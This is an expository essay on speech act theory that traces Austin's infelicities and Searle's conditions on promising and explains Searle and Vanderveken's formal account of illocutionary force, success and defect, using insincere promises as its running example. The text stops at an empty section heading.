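# Success, non-defective performance and sincerity in Searle and Vanderveken's theory of speech acts

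## Austin and Searle on what a speech act requires

A speech act is an act done in speaking or writing, such as asserting, promising, ordering, apologising or naming a ship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, English-speaking philosophers took up the subject in earnest only in the middle of the twentieth century. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin supplied much of the vocabulary, and the American philosopher John Searle worked out the first detailed analyses. In 1985 Searle and the logician Daniel Vanderveken published a formal theory in which a speech act can fail, succeed with a defect, or succeed without one. They count insincerity as a defect. A liar succeeds in asserting something but lacks the belief that the assertion expresses. Austin had already taken a similar view of insincere promises.

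Suppose Ruth tells Tom, "I promise to help you move on Saturday", and has no intention of turning up. According to Austin (1962), she has still made a promise. In *How to Do Things with Words*, the text of lectures he gave at Harvard in 1955, he rejects the view that promising is an inward act and the words only report it. On that view Ruth's report is false, because no inward act took place. Austin found the classic statement of the view in Euripides' Hippolytus, who protests that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. If the inward act were the promise, Hippolytus would not be bound by his oath, and the same excuse would be open to a bigamist who said "I do" or a gambler who said "I bet" and then refused to pay.

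Austin held that someone in Ruth's position does promise. Her promise is given in bad faith, but it is not void. We call such a promise "false" in the way we call a move in a game false, without meaning that it is an untrue statement. He granted only that her words imply a falsehood, that she intends to help. In *Lying by promising*, Marsili goes further and argues that a person who says "I promise that I will come" can also thereby assert that she will come, so that an insincere promise is a lie. Ruth has still promised on either account. A defender of the inward view could reply that she owes Tom something only for misleading him. But if she stays at home on Saturday, Tom will complain that she broke her promise, which she could do only if she had made one.

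### Force and content

Searle and Vanderveken (1985) introduce the two notions needed to describe what Ruth did on the first page of *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, where they compare "You will leave the room" with "Leave the room!" Both sentences have the content that the hearer will leave the room, but a speaker normally uses the first to make a prediction and the second to give an order. Searle and Vanderveken call the kind of act the illocutionary force, F, and what the act is about the propositional content, P. An illocutionary act (Austin's term for what a speaker does in saying something) then has the form F(P). Acts can also have the same force but different content, as with the questions "Are you going to the movies?" and "When will you see John?" In Ruth's case, F is the force of a promise and P is the proposition that she will help Tom move on Saturday.

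The notation distinguishes two kinds of negation. "I promise not to come" is a promise with a negative content, F(~P). "I do not promise to come" is an act of declining to promise, which Searle and Vanderveken write ¬F(P) on page 4. Declining is itself an act, so a person who stays silent has neither promised nor declined to promise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an argument against treating force as a piece of content that speakers usually leave unpronounced. Someone who says "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be predicting, commanding or threatening. Suppose she really said "I predict that you'll be more punctual", with the words "I predict that" left silent. This longer sentence also has a content, which she must put forward with some force, such as that of an assertion. By the same reasoning, she really said "I assert that I predict that you'll be more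 punctual", and so on without end. Nobody has to say infinitely many things to make one prediction, so it seems better to keep force out of content.

A proposition contributes to a conversation only when a speaker gives it a force. Searle and Vanderveken note on page 9 that "I promise that I will leave the room" is a complete sentence and "That I will leave the room" is not. They allow that a few acts lack a full proposition. "Hurrah for the Raiders!" has a force and an object of reference, and "Ouch" has only a force.

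### Utterance, illocution and perlocution

Searle and Vanderveken distinguish the illocutionary act from the utterance act, which is the production of words. A speaker can report rain with "It's raining" or "Il pleut", performing the same illocutionary act through different utterance acts. If Bill and John each say "I am hungry", they produce the same words but assert different things, since each refers to himself. A speaker can also produce words without performing an illocutionary act, as when testing a microphone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a person can warn someone with a gesture or a menacing look, without uttering anything.

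Austin called the production of effects on the hearer perlocutionary. By promising, Ruth may reassure Tom or raise his expectations; by stating something, a speaker may convince an audience. Unlike illocutionary acts, perlocutionary acts can't be performed just by saying that one is performing them. A speaker can promise by saying "I hereby promise" and urge by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but nobody can persuade a person by saying "I hereby persuade you." Searle and Vanderveken explain (p. 12) that a convention can make certain words count as a promise or a statement, but no convention can guarantee that a hearer ends up persuaded, amused or annoyed.

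So if Tom doubts Ruth and hires a removal firm, she has still promised, even though she has failed to reassure him. But Austin thought that a promise normally requires someone to hear it and take it as a promise, and that where this fails there is room for doubt whether the speaker promised or only tried to. If the phone line had gone dead before Ruth spoke, it would be unclear whether she had promised.

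### Austin's misfires and abuses

Austin came to these questions through a class of sentences that look like statements but, he held, are neither true nor false. "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" is one, and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is another. To say such a thing in the right circumstances is to name the ship or make the bet. He called these utterances performatives. The circumstances matter a great deal, because a man who announces his bet after the race is over has said the words and has not bet. Austin called the things that can go wrong infelicities, and he sorted them by six rules, which come to this:

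- A.1: There is an accepted conventional procedure with a conventional effect, and it includes certain people saying certain words in certain circumstances.
- A.2: The people and circumstances in the case at hand are right for that procedure.
- B.1: Everyone taking part carries the procedure out correctly.
- B.2: They carry it out completely.
- Γ.1: Where the procedure is for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, those taking part have them.
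- Γ.2: They afterwards act accordingly.

The change from Roman to Greek letters marks the division that matters most here. A breach of an A or B rule is a misfire, meaning that the speaker does not perform the intended act. Austin imagines smashing the bottle against a new ship and proclaiming "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*" when nobody had chosen him to name it. The ship does not get a name. A bet that no one takes up also fails, because the procedure is incomplete. Austin calls such acts void but accepts that the speaker has still done something. A bigamist, for example, commits bigamy even though he does not marry a second time.

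A breach of a Γ rule is an abuse, in which the speaker performs the act but the act is hollow. Ruth breaks Γ.1 when she speaks, and she also breaks Γ.2 if she stays at home on Saturday. A friend who meant to help but changed his mind on the day would break only Γ.2.

Austin accepted that one act can break two rules at once, as when someone insincerely promises a donkey a carrot. The ship case can also be classified in more than one way. The procedure may have been sound but used by the wrong person. Or, if the speaker had not even a pretence of authority, there may have been no accepted procedure for him to use, and the performance was a mockery. Austin thought that such choices did not matter in theory, which seems right so long as every option is a misfire, since the ship stays unnamed in each case. The choice would matter a good deal if a case could be classed as either a misfire or an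 abuse, because it would then be unclear whether the act had been performed at all. Austin warned that this distinction was not hard and fast either, and Searle and Vanderveken later criticized him for using "infelicitous" for both failed and defective acts.

Austin also set aside promises by actors on stage, promises in poems and acts under duress, because he thought the ways they go wrong belonged to a wider theory of language or of action. He noticed that his scheme might apply to ordinary statements as well as performatives, and remarked on the obvious similarities between a lie and a false promise.

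### Searle's conditions on promising

Austin's rules apply to weddings, wagers and wills alike, so they give little idea of what a promise in particular requires. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, set out to list conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for promising. He republished the analysis, with small changes, as *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), the third chapter of his book *Speech Acts*. He compared the task to trying to write down the rules of chess after learning the game without ever seeing them.

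The comparison with games reflects a distinction between two kinds of rules. Rules of etiquette regulate behaviour that would exist without them, whereas the rules of football create the game, and there would be no touchdowns without them. Searle called rules of the second kind constitutive and thought that they typically take the form "X counts as Y". He suggested that asking how a promise can create an obligation is like asking how a touchdown can create six points, since one can answer either question only by stating the rule.

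Searle started with the sincere, non-defective promise and gave nine conditions for it. The first is that speaker and hearer can communicate normally: they share a language, they are conscious of what they are doing, and nobody is threatening the speaker or acting in a play. The next two, on propositional content, require the speaker to express a proposition that predicates a future act of the speaker. Ruth can promise to help on Saturday, but not to have helped last week. She also cannot promise that her brother will help, though she can promise to see to it that he does. On Searle's account, someone who answers an accusation of theft with "No, I didn't, I promise you I didn't" is therefore emphatically denying the charge, not making a promise.

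The next two conditions are preparatory conditions, which concern what the speaker takes for granted. The first is that Tom must prefer that Ruth help, and Ruth must believe that he does. Searle used this condition to separate promises from threats. A teacher who "promises" to fail a lazy student unless the paper comes in on time is giving a warning or making a threat. The teacher uses the word because it is one of the strongest expressions of commitment in English. The second condition is that it must not be obvious to both Tom and Ruth that she would help anyway. In Searle's example, a happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the coming week is likely to worry her.

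The next condition, the sincerity condition, is that the speaker intends to do what she promises. Searle saw no need to add that she believes she can do it, since he took intending to do something to entail believing it possible. Marsili gives belief a larger role, allowing that a promise may be insincere either because the speaker does not intend to keep it or because she believes she will not keep it.

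The essential condition of a promise is that the speaker intends her utterance to place her under an obligation to do the thing. This intention distinguishes a promise from other speech acts about the speaker's future. Searle's example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who never had this intention and so did not promise to marry the woman who thought he had.

The last two conditions tie the promise to the meaning of the words. Searle borrowed from the philosopher Paul Grice the idea that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. He thought this was not enough. In his example, an American soldier captured by Italian troops recites the only line of German he knows, a line of verse about lemon trees, hoping they will think he is telling them that he is a German officer. He has the intentions Grice asks for, but his words do not mean "I am a German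 officer". So Searle also required that the speaker intend the hearer to recognise what she is doing through the conventional use of the sentence, and that the sentence have that use in their language. He admitted some unease about this, since a critic could say that seriously uttering a sentence with the right meaning is already enough.

### Making room for the insincere promise

Ruth has no intention of helping, so she fails the sincerity condition. Since every condition on this list is supposed to be necessary, the list excludes her promise. Searle agreed with Austin that "insincere promises are promises nonetheless", and he changed one clause to include them. Originally, the speaker had to intend to do the act. Under the revised clause, she has to intend her utterance to make her responsible for intending to do it, which Ruth can do without intending to help. Searle also removed the word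 "sincerely" from what he was defining, so the resulting analysis of promising is neutral on whether the promiser is sincere.

Searle's evidence was that nobody can say "I promise to do A but I do not intend to do A" without absurdity. This holds for honest and dishonest speakers alike, and the dishonest speaker lacks the intention, so the absurdity cannot come from the intention itself. Searle called it a clue that in promising one takes responsibility for the intention. "Clue" seems about right, because the absurdity shows some link between promising and intending but leaves open what it means to take responsibility for a state of mind.

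The new clause differs from the essential condition, although both speak of the speaker as bound in some way. Suppose Ruth has a change of heart and turns up on Saturday after all. She has then done everything she was obliged to do, but Tom could still reproach her, if he found out, for not having meant it when she spoke.

The essential condition, which Searle left unchanged, raises a harder problem. It still requires the speaker to intend to take on an obligation. Suppose a more thorough deceiver than Ruth says "I promise" and wants Tom to believe that she is binding herself, but privately has no intention of doing so. Taken literally, the condition implies that she has not promised, and Hippolytus again has his excuse. Searle's remark about Mr Pickwick supports this reading, since he adds that a speaker who can demonstrate that he lacked this intention has proved that he made no promise.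 That is the right result for Pickwick, who was honestly misunderstood, but it looks wrong for the deceiver, at least to anyone who accepts Austin's reasons for holding people to their words. Searle does not discuss the deceiver's case.

From the conditions Searle drew five rules for using a phrase like "I promise". Four have the form "utter this only if ..." and cover content, the two preparatory matters and sincerity. The fifth, the essential rule, is constitutive: the utterance counts as undertaking an obligation. Searle held that the essential rule applies only if the content rule and both preparatory rules are satisfied. He did not make it depend on the sincerity rule, which is the right result if an insincere promise is to put Ruth under an obligation. But the ordering also implies, awkwardly, that if Ruth promises help that Tom does not want, her words do not count as undertaking anything.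 By 1985 Searle had changed his view, and he and Vanderveken hold on pages 16 and 17 that a speaker can succeed in promising what the hearer does not want, and that the promise is then merely defective.

### From one kind of act to all of them

*The structure of illocutionary acts* gives conditions for a promise that is both successful and non-defective. Searle notes there that some defects prevent the act from being performed and others do not, but his single list of conditions does not show which are which. He made the distinction explicit for sincerity by rewriting that condition. For the other conditions, readers have to infer it from his remarks.

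Searle had also analysed only one force in detail, and the 1965 paper closes with sketches of a few others, each a sentence or two long. To give an order, the speaker must have authority over the hearer (preparatory), must want the act done (sincerity), and must be attempting to get the hearer to do it (essential). For an assertion, there must be some basis for supposing the proposition true, the speaker must believe it, and the utterance must be an attempt to inform the hearer and convince him. "Hello" has no propositional content and no sincerity condition, so on this account a greeting cannot be insincere. Searle left the rest as a proposal for further research. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* continues that work by setting out to classify the different types of illocutionary force (F). In it, Searle asks what makes one utterance a report, another a prediction and a third a promise.

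Even a good classification of the forces that English speakers use would not be a general theory of force. Searle and Vanderveken write in their preface (p. ix) that logicians had studied particular types of speech act, such as directives (orders, requests and the like), but that to their knowledge nobody had tried to formalise a general theory. They wanted one that covered every possible force in any possible language, including forces for which no language has a verb. They therefore had to say what a force is and whether one can build all forces from a few primitive ones. They began by dividing force into seven components.

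## The seven components of illocutionary force

By Searle and Vanderveken's definition (p. 20), two acts have the same illocutionary force exactly when they agree in seven components. The clearest way to explain a component is to find two acts that differ in it but agree in the other six. For four of the components, English has verbs that name such a pair. The other three are harder to isolate because the components partly depend on one another.

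### What each component is

The illocutionary point is the purpose that a speaker achieves simply by performing an act of a given type. The point of a promise is to commit oneself to do something, whatever else the speaker hopes to gain. The point is the most important component but not the only one, since a request and an order have the same point. It is also hard to change the point without changing another component. If Ruth says "I'll be there on Saturday", she may be predicting where she will be or committing herself to be there. The two acts differ in point and also in the mental state she expresses, which is a belief if she is predicting and an intention if she is committing herself.

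The mode of achievement is the special way, if any, in which the speaker has to achieve the point. Requesting that someone move his car and telling him to move it differ only in mode. Both are attempts to get him to move the car, but only a speaker who requests it allows him to refuse (pp. 199–200).

The degree of strength of the illocutionary point is how strongly the speaker achieves it. Someone who suggests that a guest leave makes a weaker attempt to get him to leave than someone who directs him to. The first speaker also expresses a weaker desire, so the two acts differ in two components.

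Propositional content conditions restrict what an act of a given force can be about. A report is an assertion about the past or present (p. 187), so a forecaster can report yesterday's snow but not tomorrow's. People can apologise only for things they are responsible for, so nobody can apologise for the elliptical orbits of the planets.

Preparatory conditions, which the speaker takes for granted, distinguish informing from reminding. To inform someone of a fact is to assert it while presupposing that he does not already know it. To remind him of it is to assert it while presupposing that he once knew it and might have forgotten (p. 185). These presuppositions come from the force, but others come from the content and remain when the force changes. For example, a speaker who asserts that Jones has stopped beating his wife presupposes that Jones used to beat her, and so does a speaker who asks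 whether Jones has stopped.

Sincerity conditions are the mental states that the speaker expresses, whether or not she has them. Someone who complains that the firm has closed asserts that it has closed and expresses dissatisfaction. Someone who laments it also expresses sadness, which is the only difference between Searle and Vanderveken's definitions of the two verbs (p. 192).

The last component is the degree of strength of the sincerity conditions. An ordinary order differs only in this component from an order with which the speaker expresses an unusually strong desire, though English has no separate verbs for the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead uses requesting and imploring as its example, and treats them as alike in the other six components. By the book's definitions, however, someone who implores also asks more humbly and makes a stronger attempt to get the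 hearer to act (p. 204).

### The notation

Searle and Vanderveken represent each force as a list of seven items. The definitions refer to a context of utterance, *i*, which consists of a speaker, a hearer, a time, a place and the world of the utterance.

- Π is the point, a relation between contexts and propositions. "*i*ΠP" means that the speaker in context *i* achieves the point Π on the proposition P.
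- mode(F) is a function whose value is 1 if the speaker achieves the point, or is committed to it, in the way that F requires.
- degree(F) is a whole number for the strength of the point.
- Prop(F) gives, for each context, the set of propositions that can be the content of an act with force F.
- Σ gives, for each context and content, the set of propositions that the speaker presupposes. These are the preparatory conditions.
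- Ψ gives, for each context and content, the set of mental states that the speaker expresses.
- η(F) is a whole number for the strength of those states.

Most of these items are functions because their values depend on the occasion. For example, on a Friday, Prop(promise) includes the proposition that Ruth helps Tom the next day. By Sunday that same proposition is about the past, so Prop(promise) excludes it, although the force of promising has not changed.

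For Ruth's promise, Π is the commissive point, committing oneself to do something. The mode is putting herself under an obligation, which raises degree(F), the strength of her commitment, to +1. Prop(F) contains propositions about her own future actions. Σ contains the propositions that she is able to help Tom and that her help would be good for him. Ψ contains the intention to help. The strength of that intention, η, stays at 0, the medium value, because the definition of "promise" on page 192 includes no increase in η over a plain commitment.

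Searle and Vanderveken's statement that a force *is* a septuple (p. 46) should probably not be taken literally. In *La logique illocutoire*, a long review of the book, Meunier (1986) pointed out that they often write "is" where they are only matching a set-theoretic object with a notion from the informal theory of speech acts. An order is something a person does, and the list of seven items represents the features that make it an order.

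### The five points

Searle and Vanderveken recognise five illocutionary points (pp. 37–40):

- Assertive (Π₁): the speaker represents something as being the case, as in stating, predicting and testifying.
- Commissive (Π₂): the speaker commits herself to doing something, as in promising, vowing and threatening.
- Directive (Π₃): the speaker tries to get the hearer to do something, as in requesting, ordering and advising.
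- Declarative (Π₄): the speaker makes something the case by saying that it is, as in adjourning a meeting or resigning.
- Expressive (Π₅): the speaker expresses an attitude to some state of affairs, as in apologising, thanking and congratulating.

The list comes from the taxonomy paper, which Searle wrote in 1971. The book adds an exact statement of each point's conditions (pp. 112–113).

| Point | Content condition | Preparatory condition | Sincerity condition |
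|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | None | The speaker has reasons supporting the truth of P | Belief that P |
| Commissive | P is a future course of action of the speaker | The speaker is able to carry it out | Intention to carry it out |
| Directive | P is a future course of action of the hearer | The hearer is able to carry it out | Desire that the hearer carry it out |
| Declarative | None | The speaker has the power or authority to bring P about by the utterance | Belief that she is bringing P about, and desire to do so |
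| Expressive | None | None | None in particular |

Every force with a given point has at least the conditions in its row. For instance, promises, vows and threats all express an intention. Particular forces also have further conditions. Promising has the special condition that Tom wants Ruth's help or would benefit from it, which does not apply to vows. The expressive row is empty because expressive acts have so little in common. Each expressive force has its own mental state, such as sorrow for apologies and gratitude for thanks.

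Most expressive acts also presuppose that their content is true. Congratulating a runner on winning a race, for example, presupposes that she won it. But this can't be a condition on all expressive acts, because "If only John would come!" expresses a desire for something that may never happen.

### Measuring strength

The numbers for strength give only a ranking, with zero for medium strength. Only acts with the same illocutionary point can be compared in strength, so a vow cannot be ranked against an order. Searle and Vanderveken place the common verbs roughly as follows (pp. 99–101).

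| Point | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | suggest, conjecture, hypothesize | assert, report, inform, remind, predict | insist, swear, testify |
| Commissive | (no verb) | commit, accept, consent, threaten | promise, vow, pledge |
| Directive | suggest, advise, recommend | ask, request, tell | order, command, demand, beg, implore |

Searle and Vanderveken explain the gap in the commissive row by saying that people have little use for a special word for a weak commitment, since they can say "I intend to do it, but I can't promise to." The table omits declarations because they all have strength zero; a chairman, for example, either adjourns the meeting or doesn't.

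A speaker who achieves any of the other points with one degree of strength also achieves it with every lower degree. For example, someone who insists that a guest leave also achieves the directive point with the lower strength of a suggestion (p. 42).

Orders and pleas both have strength +1, but for different reasons. An officer's order is strong because he invokes his power or authority, and he may express only a medium desire that the soldier obey. A person who begs has no authority to invoke, and her plea is strong because she expresses a strong desire. Searle and Vanderveken cover both cases with one rule (p. 117):

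degree(F) = the maximum of η(F) and |mode(F)|

Here |mode(F)| is the minimum strength that the mode requires. For an order, η is 0 and |mode(F)| is +1, so the point has strength +1. For begging, η is +1, which is enough to give the same strength.

This rule explains why no two acts can differ only in the strength of their point. The mode and η determine degree(F), so degree(F) cannot change unless one of them does. However, η can change without affecting degree(F). If an officer expresses an unusually strong desire while giving an order, η rises from 0 to +1 and the maximum remains +1, so the order differs from an ordinary one only in the strength of its sincerity condition.

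The rule also implies that the two sources of strength are not additive. A father who orders his daughter off a frozen lake, and lets her hear how desperately he wants her to come back, makes an attempt of strength +1, the same as if he had done only one of these. Some readers will find that implausible. Searle and Vanderveken admit that a realistic ordering of English verbs is difficult and that their three levels involve some idealization (p. 99), so it would be unwise to put much weight on such cases.

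One of the seven components follows from two others, so six would be enough to identify a force. Vanderveken later listed six in *La Théorie des actes de discours et l'analyse de la conversation*. He kept a single degree of strength and illustrated it with the stronger desire a speaker expresses when supplicating. Meunier had credited the discovery of degrees of strength to the formal approach, and thought the informal theory could not have led to it alone. This seems too generous, as any competent speaker knows that insisting is stronger than suggesting. The maximum rule is less obvious, and formalizing the theory probably did help there.

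### Building forces from five primitives

Searle and Vanderveken suppose that one can construct every possible force from five primitive ones, one for each point, and call this the hypothesis of constructibility (p. 49). A primitive force has only the conditions in the table of points, strength zero, and no special mode, except that a speaker who makes a declaration has to invoke her power to do so. The nearest English verbs to four of the primitives are "assert", "commit", "direct" and "declare". The primitive expressive has no verb, and it is a strange case because nobody can express an attitude without expressing a particular one. Vanderveken calls it a limiting case and assigns it to exclamatory sentences.

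One then obtains other forces by applying operations, each of which leaves the point alone:

- Adding a content condition turns assertion into reporting.
- Adding a preparatory condition turns assertion into reminding.
- Adding a sincerity condition turns assertion into complaining.
- Restricting the mode turns the primitive directive into a request.
- Raising the strength by one degree turns the primitive commissive into a pledge, and one can lower the strength in the same way.

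On page 73, Searle and Vanderveken construct "advise" from the primitive directive, which they write as "!". In this directive, which has strength zero, the speaker tries to get the hearer to do something, presupposes that he can do it, and expresses a desire that he do it. Lowering the strength by one, so that degree(F) and η(F) are both −1, gives suggesting. Adding the preparatory condition that the action is good for the hearer then gives advising. So a doctor who advises Tom to rest his back makes a weak attempt to get him to rest, presupposes that he can rest and would benefit from it, and expresses a mild desire that he do so.

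The desire is the least convincing part of this analysis. A lawyer can advise a client to settle without caring whether the client settles, and such advice does not seem insincere. But the operations can only weaken the desire, not remove it, because the directive point fixes it as a condition. The theory can therefore accommodate the indifferent lawyer only by denying that such advice has the directive point. Searle and Vanderveken do recognise a second, assertive sense of "advise", as in "I advise you that the train will be late", and perhaps the lawyer is only asserting that a settlement would be best.

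The same method shows which verbs are missing or redundant. If we strengthen a directive and add the condition that the action is good for the hearer, we get a force of strong advice, for which English has no exact word. "Urge" comes close, but people can urge an action that is not in the hearer's interest. Vanderveken argues that the French verb *déconseiller* ("advise against") names the same force as "advise", because advising someone against an action is just advising him not to do it, with the negation in the propositional content.

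Searle and Vanderveken are less consistent about "recommend". On page 66 they define it as suggesting an action while presupposing that the action is good. On page 203 they define it as advising with the same presupposition, so the speaker must also presuppose that the action is good for the hearer. The earlier definition seems better, since one can recommend that a wealthy friend give money to a hospital without presupposing that the friend will benefit.

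Searle and Vanderveken derive "testify" from assertion, which they write as "⊢", also in two steps (pp. 188–189). The first step restricts the mode so that the speaker commits herself to the truth of P under oath. An oath requires a strength of at least +1, so degree(F) rises from 0 to +1 by the maximum rule, and the result is swearing that something is true. The second step restricts the mode further, so that the speaker asserts P in her capacity as a witness. This adds the preparatory condition that she witnessed the events or is personally acquainted with the facts. Neither step raises η, so a witness binds herself more strongly to the truth than someone chatting over dinner but need not express a stronger belief, a consequence Searle and Vanderveken accept (p. 46).

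A new condition has to be consistent with the existing ones, since otherwise nobody could perform the resulting act. It also has to be "linguistically significant". English once had a verb "macarize", which meant to call someone happy, but Searle and Vanderveken deny that it named a force of its own (p. 65). They say the same about a made-up speech act that presupposes the speaker is standing on his head. If every such difference counted, no two utterances would have the same force, because any two utterances differ in some way.

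Searle and Vanderveken explain linguistic significance by pointing to matters that pervade human conversation, such as time, place, the status and abilities of speaker and hearer, and what is in their interest. They allow that other creatures might care about other things. This is reasonable, but it means the formal theory alone does not determine how many forces there are, because someone must first decide which differences matter to people.

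### Are there exactly five points?

The list of illocutionary points matters a great deal because each point fixes so many other conditions. Yet Searle and Vanderveken's formal theory lists the five points without defining "illocutionary point". They say that a definition would require a theory of intentionality (the capacity of mental states and utterances to be about things), which is beyond the scope of the book (p. 37). Meunier objected more generally that the formal system rests on a theory of human action that Searle and Vanderveken never spell out. The objection is especially strong here because, without a definition, readers cannot check whether a proposed sixth point is really a point.

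Searle and Vanderveken argue from directions of fit that the list is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains direction of fit with an example derived from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but the shopper is supposed to make his purchases match his list, whereas the detective is supposed to make his list match the purchases.

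In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle imagines that the shopper has bought pork chops, but both his list and the detective's have "bacon". The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops", but the shopper can't correct his that way. The detective's list has the word-to-world direction of fit, and the shopper's has the world-to-word direction.

Searle and Vanderveken distinguish four directions of fit (pp. 52–54). Assertives have the word-to-world direction, since their content is supposed to match the facts. Commissives and directives have the world-to-word direction but differ in who has to change the world. Ruth has to keep her promise, whereas the hearer has to carry out an order. Declarations have a double direction, because the chairman makes it true that the meeting is over by representing it as over. Expressives have a null direction. Someone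 who apologises for stepping on a stranger's toe takes it for granted that he did, and is neither informing her of it nor trying to bring it about.

Searle and Vanderveken argue that language can relate a content to the world in only these four ways. The world-to-word direction yields two illocutionary points, because either the speaker or the hearer can be responsible for changing the world. The other three directions yield one each, so there are five points in all.

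This gives the list a rationale but does not prove it. The four directions would give four points, and the fifth depends on a further judgement that the difference between speaker and hearer matters enough to divide one direction into two points. Somebody could make a similar judgement about the null direction and give thanks and condolences separate points. The reasoning may also be circular. Searle and Vanderveken say that an act's direction of fit is a consequence of its point (p. 92), so it is hard to see how one could establish what directions there are without first deciding what points there are.

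One might want further illocutionary points for cursing, complaining or supposing. Searle and Vanderveken can treat cursing as a declaration that the hearer is under God's malediction (p. 209), and complaining as a kind of assertion. Supposing is harder to classify. A person who says "Suppose the train is late" need not believe that it will be, or have any reason to think so, so on their account she is not making an assertion. Perhaps she is directing the hearer to consider the possibility.

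Questions raise a similar problem. Searle and Vanderveken treat a question as a request that the hearer perform a speech act, usually an assertion (p. 199). Kissine, in *Non-Assertion Speech Acts*, regards the exact relation of questions to directives and assertions as an important problem. The difficulty shows when someone alone in the house asks "Where did I leave my keys?" One can call this a request to herself, but the main reason to do so seems to be to preserve the classification.

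Acts that combine two illocutionary points are less of a problem for the list of five, because they don't require a sixth. A host who invites Tom to dinner both tries to get him to come and commits himself to feeding him. Searle and Vanderveken accept that a single utterance often has more than one of the five points (p. 52), and they analyse a guarantee as an assertion together with a conditional promise of compensation (p. 197).

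The better evidence for the list of five points is that Searle and Vanderveken define over a hundred English verbs in their last chapter using only these points and the other components. This is a good reason to think that five points are enough for the ordinary vocabulary of English, but a weaker reason to think that any possible language must have exactly five. A theorist who started with four or seven points might be able to define the same verbs by adjusting the other conditions.

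## When an act succeeds, when it is defective and when it is satisfied

The seven components describe a kind of act, such as promising. Whether Ruth has performed an act of that kind also depends on who was speaking to whom, when, and in what circumstances. Searle and Vanderveken therefore define success and defect relative to a context of utterance, written *i* in their notation.

### Contexts of utterance

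A context has five coordinates: a speaker, a hearer, a time, a place and a world (pp. 27–29). If Ruth talks to Tom in his kitchen at noon on a Monday in world *w*, the context *i* is (Ruth, Tom, Monday noon, Tom's kitchen, *w*). A list of five such items is a context only if the speaker and hearer exist in *w* at that time and the speaker is at that place (p. 31).

The speaker, hearer and time help determine what an utterance is about, since words like "I", "you" and "tomorrow" depend on them. The world includes every other fact about the situation that is relevant to the act, especially what the speaker and hearer believe, want and intend. Searle and Vanderveken take the term "world" from modal logic, where a possible world is a way things might have been. This lets them compare situations that differ only in these other facts. "Leave the room!" may be an order in a world where the speaker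 has authority over the hearer and invokes it, but only a request in a world where he has none (p. 28).

Most facts about a world don't affect whether an act succeeds. The ones that do, according to page 30, are which points the speaker means to achieve and does achieve, and how; which propositions she expresses; what she presupposes; and which mental states she expresses, and how strongly. The list does not include whether she actually has those mental states.

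### From success to non-defective performance

Suppose Ruth owes Tom 200 euros and tells him on Monday, "I promise to repay you on Friday." F is the force of a promise, and P is the proposition that Ruth repays Tom the 200 euros on Friday. By the definition on pages 75 and 76, a speaker succeeds in performing F(P) in context *i* exactly when all of the following hold:

- She achieves the point of F on P, in the mode and with the strength that F requires. In symbols, *i*ΠᵏP, where k = degree(F), and mode(F)(*i*, P) = 1.
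- She expresses P, and P is a content that F allows in that context: P ∈ Prop(F)(*i*).
- She presupposes every proposition in Σ(*i*, P) and in σ(P).
- She expresses every mental state in Ψ(*i*, P), with strength η(F).

The only new term is σ(P), the set of propositions that the content presupposes, whatever the force. Nobody can repay money she never borrowed, so here σ(P) includes the proposition that Tom lent Ruth 200 euros. Ruth meets all four conditions. She commits herself to repaying Tom, and does so by putting herself under an obligation. The repayment is a future action of hers. She takes it for granted that she borrowed the money, that she can pay it back and that Tom will benefit. She also expresses an intention to pay.

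A speaker performs the act non-defectively (pp. 78, 118) when she succeeds in performing it and two further conditions hold:

- Every proposition in Σ(*i*, P) and in σ(P) is true in the world of the context.
- For every state m(P) in Ψ(*i*, P), such as an intention that P, the speaker has that state at the time of the utterance.

So to succeed in promising, Ruth only has to presuppose that she can repay Tom and express an intention to do so. To succeed without defect, she has to be able to repay him and really intend to. Searle and Vanderveken think a successful act can be defective only because a presupposition is false or the speaker is insincere (p. 23).

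A false presupposition in the content can make an act defective and also prevent it from being satisfied. Suppose Ruth promises to repay Tom, but they have both misremembered and Tom's brother lent her the money. Ruth still succeeds in promising, because she presupposes that Tom made the loan, but the promise is defective. She also can't keep it. Searle and Vanderveken treat a proposition with a false presupposition as false (p. 32), so even if Ruth hands Tom 200 euros on Friday, it is still false that she repays him.

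### Failing and not trying

On page 79, Searle and Vanderveken distinguish failing to perform an act from simply not performing it. They say that a speaker fails when she utters a sentence that expresses the act, intending to perform it, but the other conditions of success do not hold. If one of them said to the other "I hereby excommunicate you", he would fail, because he has no power to excommunicate anyone. He does not fail when he is simply eating lunch and not trying to excommunicate anyone.

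They write φ*(*i*) for the set of acts that the speaker expresses in *i* with the intention of performing them. In each context, an act A then has one of three values:

- 1 (success), if the speaker performs A.
- 2 (failure), if A is in φ*(*i*) but the speaker does not perform it.
- 3 (neither), if A is not in φ*(*i*).

A proposition, by contrast, is either true or false in every world. Searle and Vanderveken are not quite consistent about this contrast, since on page 32 they use only two values, 1 for success and 0 for failure. This works only if "failure" there means any non-performance, including silence.

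The act of declining to promise, ¬F(P), has its own value. If Ruth says "I do not promise to repay you", the promise has value 3 and the act of declining has value 1. If she stays silent, both have value 3.

Some acts can never succeed (value 1). One of the examples on page 6 is "I promise you not to keep this promise." To succeed, the speaker would have to commit herself to breaking the commitment she was making. Searle and Vanderveken call such acts self-defeating. A speaker who attempts one fails, and the act has value 3 for anyone who does not attempt it.

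This notion of failure is narrower than the ordinary one. A person who has laryngitis, or whose hearer is deaf, may try to promise and fail, but Searle and Vanderveken set both cases aside as irrelevant to their logic. If Ruth has lost her voice, she utters no sentence, so her promise gets value 3. They explain this value as meaning that the speaker does not try, which is wrong here because Ruth tried hard. If Tom is deaf, a promise to him lies outside the theory, because Searle and Vanderveken assume that the hearer understands the utterance (p. 21). Their definitions therefore do not settle Austin's question whether a promise that nobody hears is a promise.

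### Acts built out of other acts

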